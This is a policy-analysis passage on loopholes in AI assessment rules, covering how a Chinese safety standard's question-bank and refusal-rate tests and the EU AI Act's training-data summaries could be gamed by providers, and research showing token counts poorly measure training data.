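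A model can pass the test while failing completely on some subjects. Assessors pick at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be free of all the listed risks. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, and the model gives a forbidden answer to every question about three of the 17 main risks but answers the rest acceptably. If each of the three risks has the minimum of 50 questions, they make up 150 of the 2,000, or 7.5 per cent. The model would score about 92.5 per cent and pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this.

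A provider can also train its model on the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model, then retesting it. This is sensible during development, but if the final assessment uses the same questions, the model may have learned the right answers to those questions and little else, like the pupils in Texarkana. The standard calls for monthly updates to the bank, which would help if the new questions differ in substance from the old ones.

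Other parts of the standard are harder to satisfy on paper. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. A provider could easily pass either test alone, with a model that refuses everything or one that refuses nothing. To pass both, the model must tell the two kinds of question apart, at least for the questions in the banks.

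The checks on training data also leave the provider less choice. The assessor samples items at random, so the provider can't improve the result by picking out a few thousand clean ones. The assessor looks at 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Even with billions of items in the dataset, a random sample of that size estimates a share near 96 per cent to within about 0.6 percentage points. But it is of little use for finding rare items. If one item in 100,000 contained instructions for a weapon, the assessor would probably see none of them.

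The wording of the rule creates a predictable risk that providers will pad their question banks with easy questions, but no one has documented this happening here. CSET's editor doubts that anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. That doubt is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of padding.

### Data size in European rules

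The European Union doesn't require developers to use a minimum amount of data, but it treats the amount as a sign of how powerful a model might be. When the Commission decides whether a model below the compute trigger poses systemic risk, it can consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. One is the quality or size of the dataset, "for example measured through tokens". Others include the number of parameters, the compute used, test results and the number of users.

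Annex XIII sets no token threshold, so a developer can't avoid designation by stopping just below one. If the Commission did rely heavily on the token count, developers would have a reason to train on fewer, better tokens. That would also lower their compute total, because the usual estimate multiplies parameters by tokens.

Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, partly so that copyright holders and others can find out whether their material was used. In the Commission's template, from July 2025, developers report the size of their text data only as one of three ranges: below 1 billion tokens, from 1 billion to 10 trillion, or above 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000. For data they have collected from websites, developers list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains,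 whichever is fewer.

Ranking websites by volume favours big ones over important ones. A medical journal with 2 million words of expert text may fall outside the top 10 per cent, while a shopping site with 2 billion words of product descriptions is near the top. The journal's publisher then won't find it on the list, even though the model may have learned much more about medicine from the journal.

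A developer could push a domain off the list by collecting more data. Suppose it has used 1,000 domains and must name the 100 largest, and a newspaper that might sue is number 95. If the developer adds ten larger domains that nobody would object to, it must name 101 of 1,010, and the newspaper drops to number 105. The summary would be accurate but would omit the newspaper, even though the model was trained on it. There is no sign that a developer has done this, and one that feared a lawsuit might leave the newspaper out of its training data instead.

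### How much can equal numbers of tokens differ?

Recent experiments show that a token count is a poor measure of what a model can learn from the data. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared large collections of web text with smaller, strictly filtered selections from them. With suitable changes to the training method, a model trained on a filtered selection ten times over could do better than one trained once on the original collection, which was ten times as large. Both models processed the same number of tokens, but the first saw only a tenth as much distinct text.

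Synthetic data can make a similar difference, depending on how developers use it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on web text, text that another model had rephrased, and artificial textbooks. With larger amounts of data, training on a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text was 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone at reaching the same accuracy in predicting text. At five times the speed, 2 trillion tokens of the mixture would give the same accuracy as 10 trillion tokens of web text. But training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and artificial textbooks alone gave worse results on many subjects. A regulator therefore couldn't correct a token count by giving synthetic tokens a fixed higher or lower value.

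*BeyondWeb*, by Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025), reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of the team's synthetic data outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from Cosmopedia, an older synthetic dataset. By the usual formula, training took about 3.2 × 10^21 operations for the smaller model and 8.6 × 10^21 for the larger one. The team works for DatologyAI, which sells help with choosing and improving training data, so independent replication would make the result more convincing.

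All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. The size of the gains also depends on the baseline data, so a developer that already filters its data carefully has less to gain than one that starts with raw web pages.

Repetition also makes the count ambiguous. If a developer trains a model on the same 1 trillion tokens ten times, it could truthfully report a dataset of 1 trillion tokens or say that the model processed 10 trillion. The compute formula uses the larger number, while a publisher who wants to know how much text the developer used needs the smaller one.
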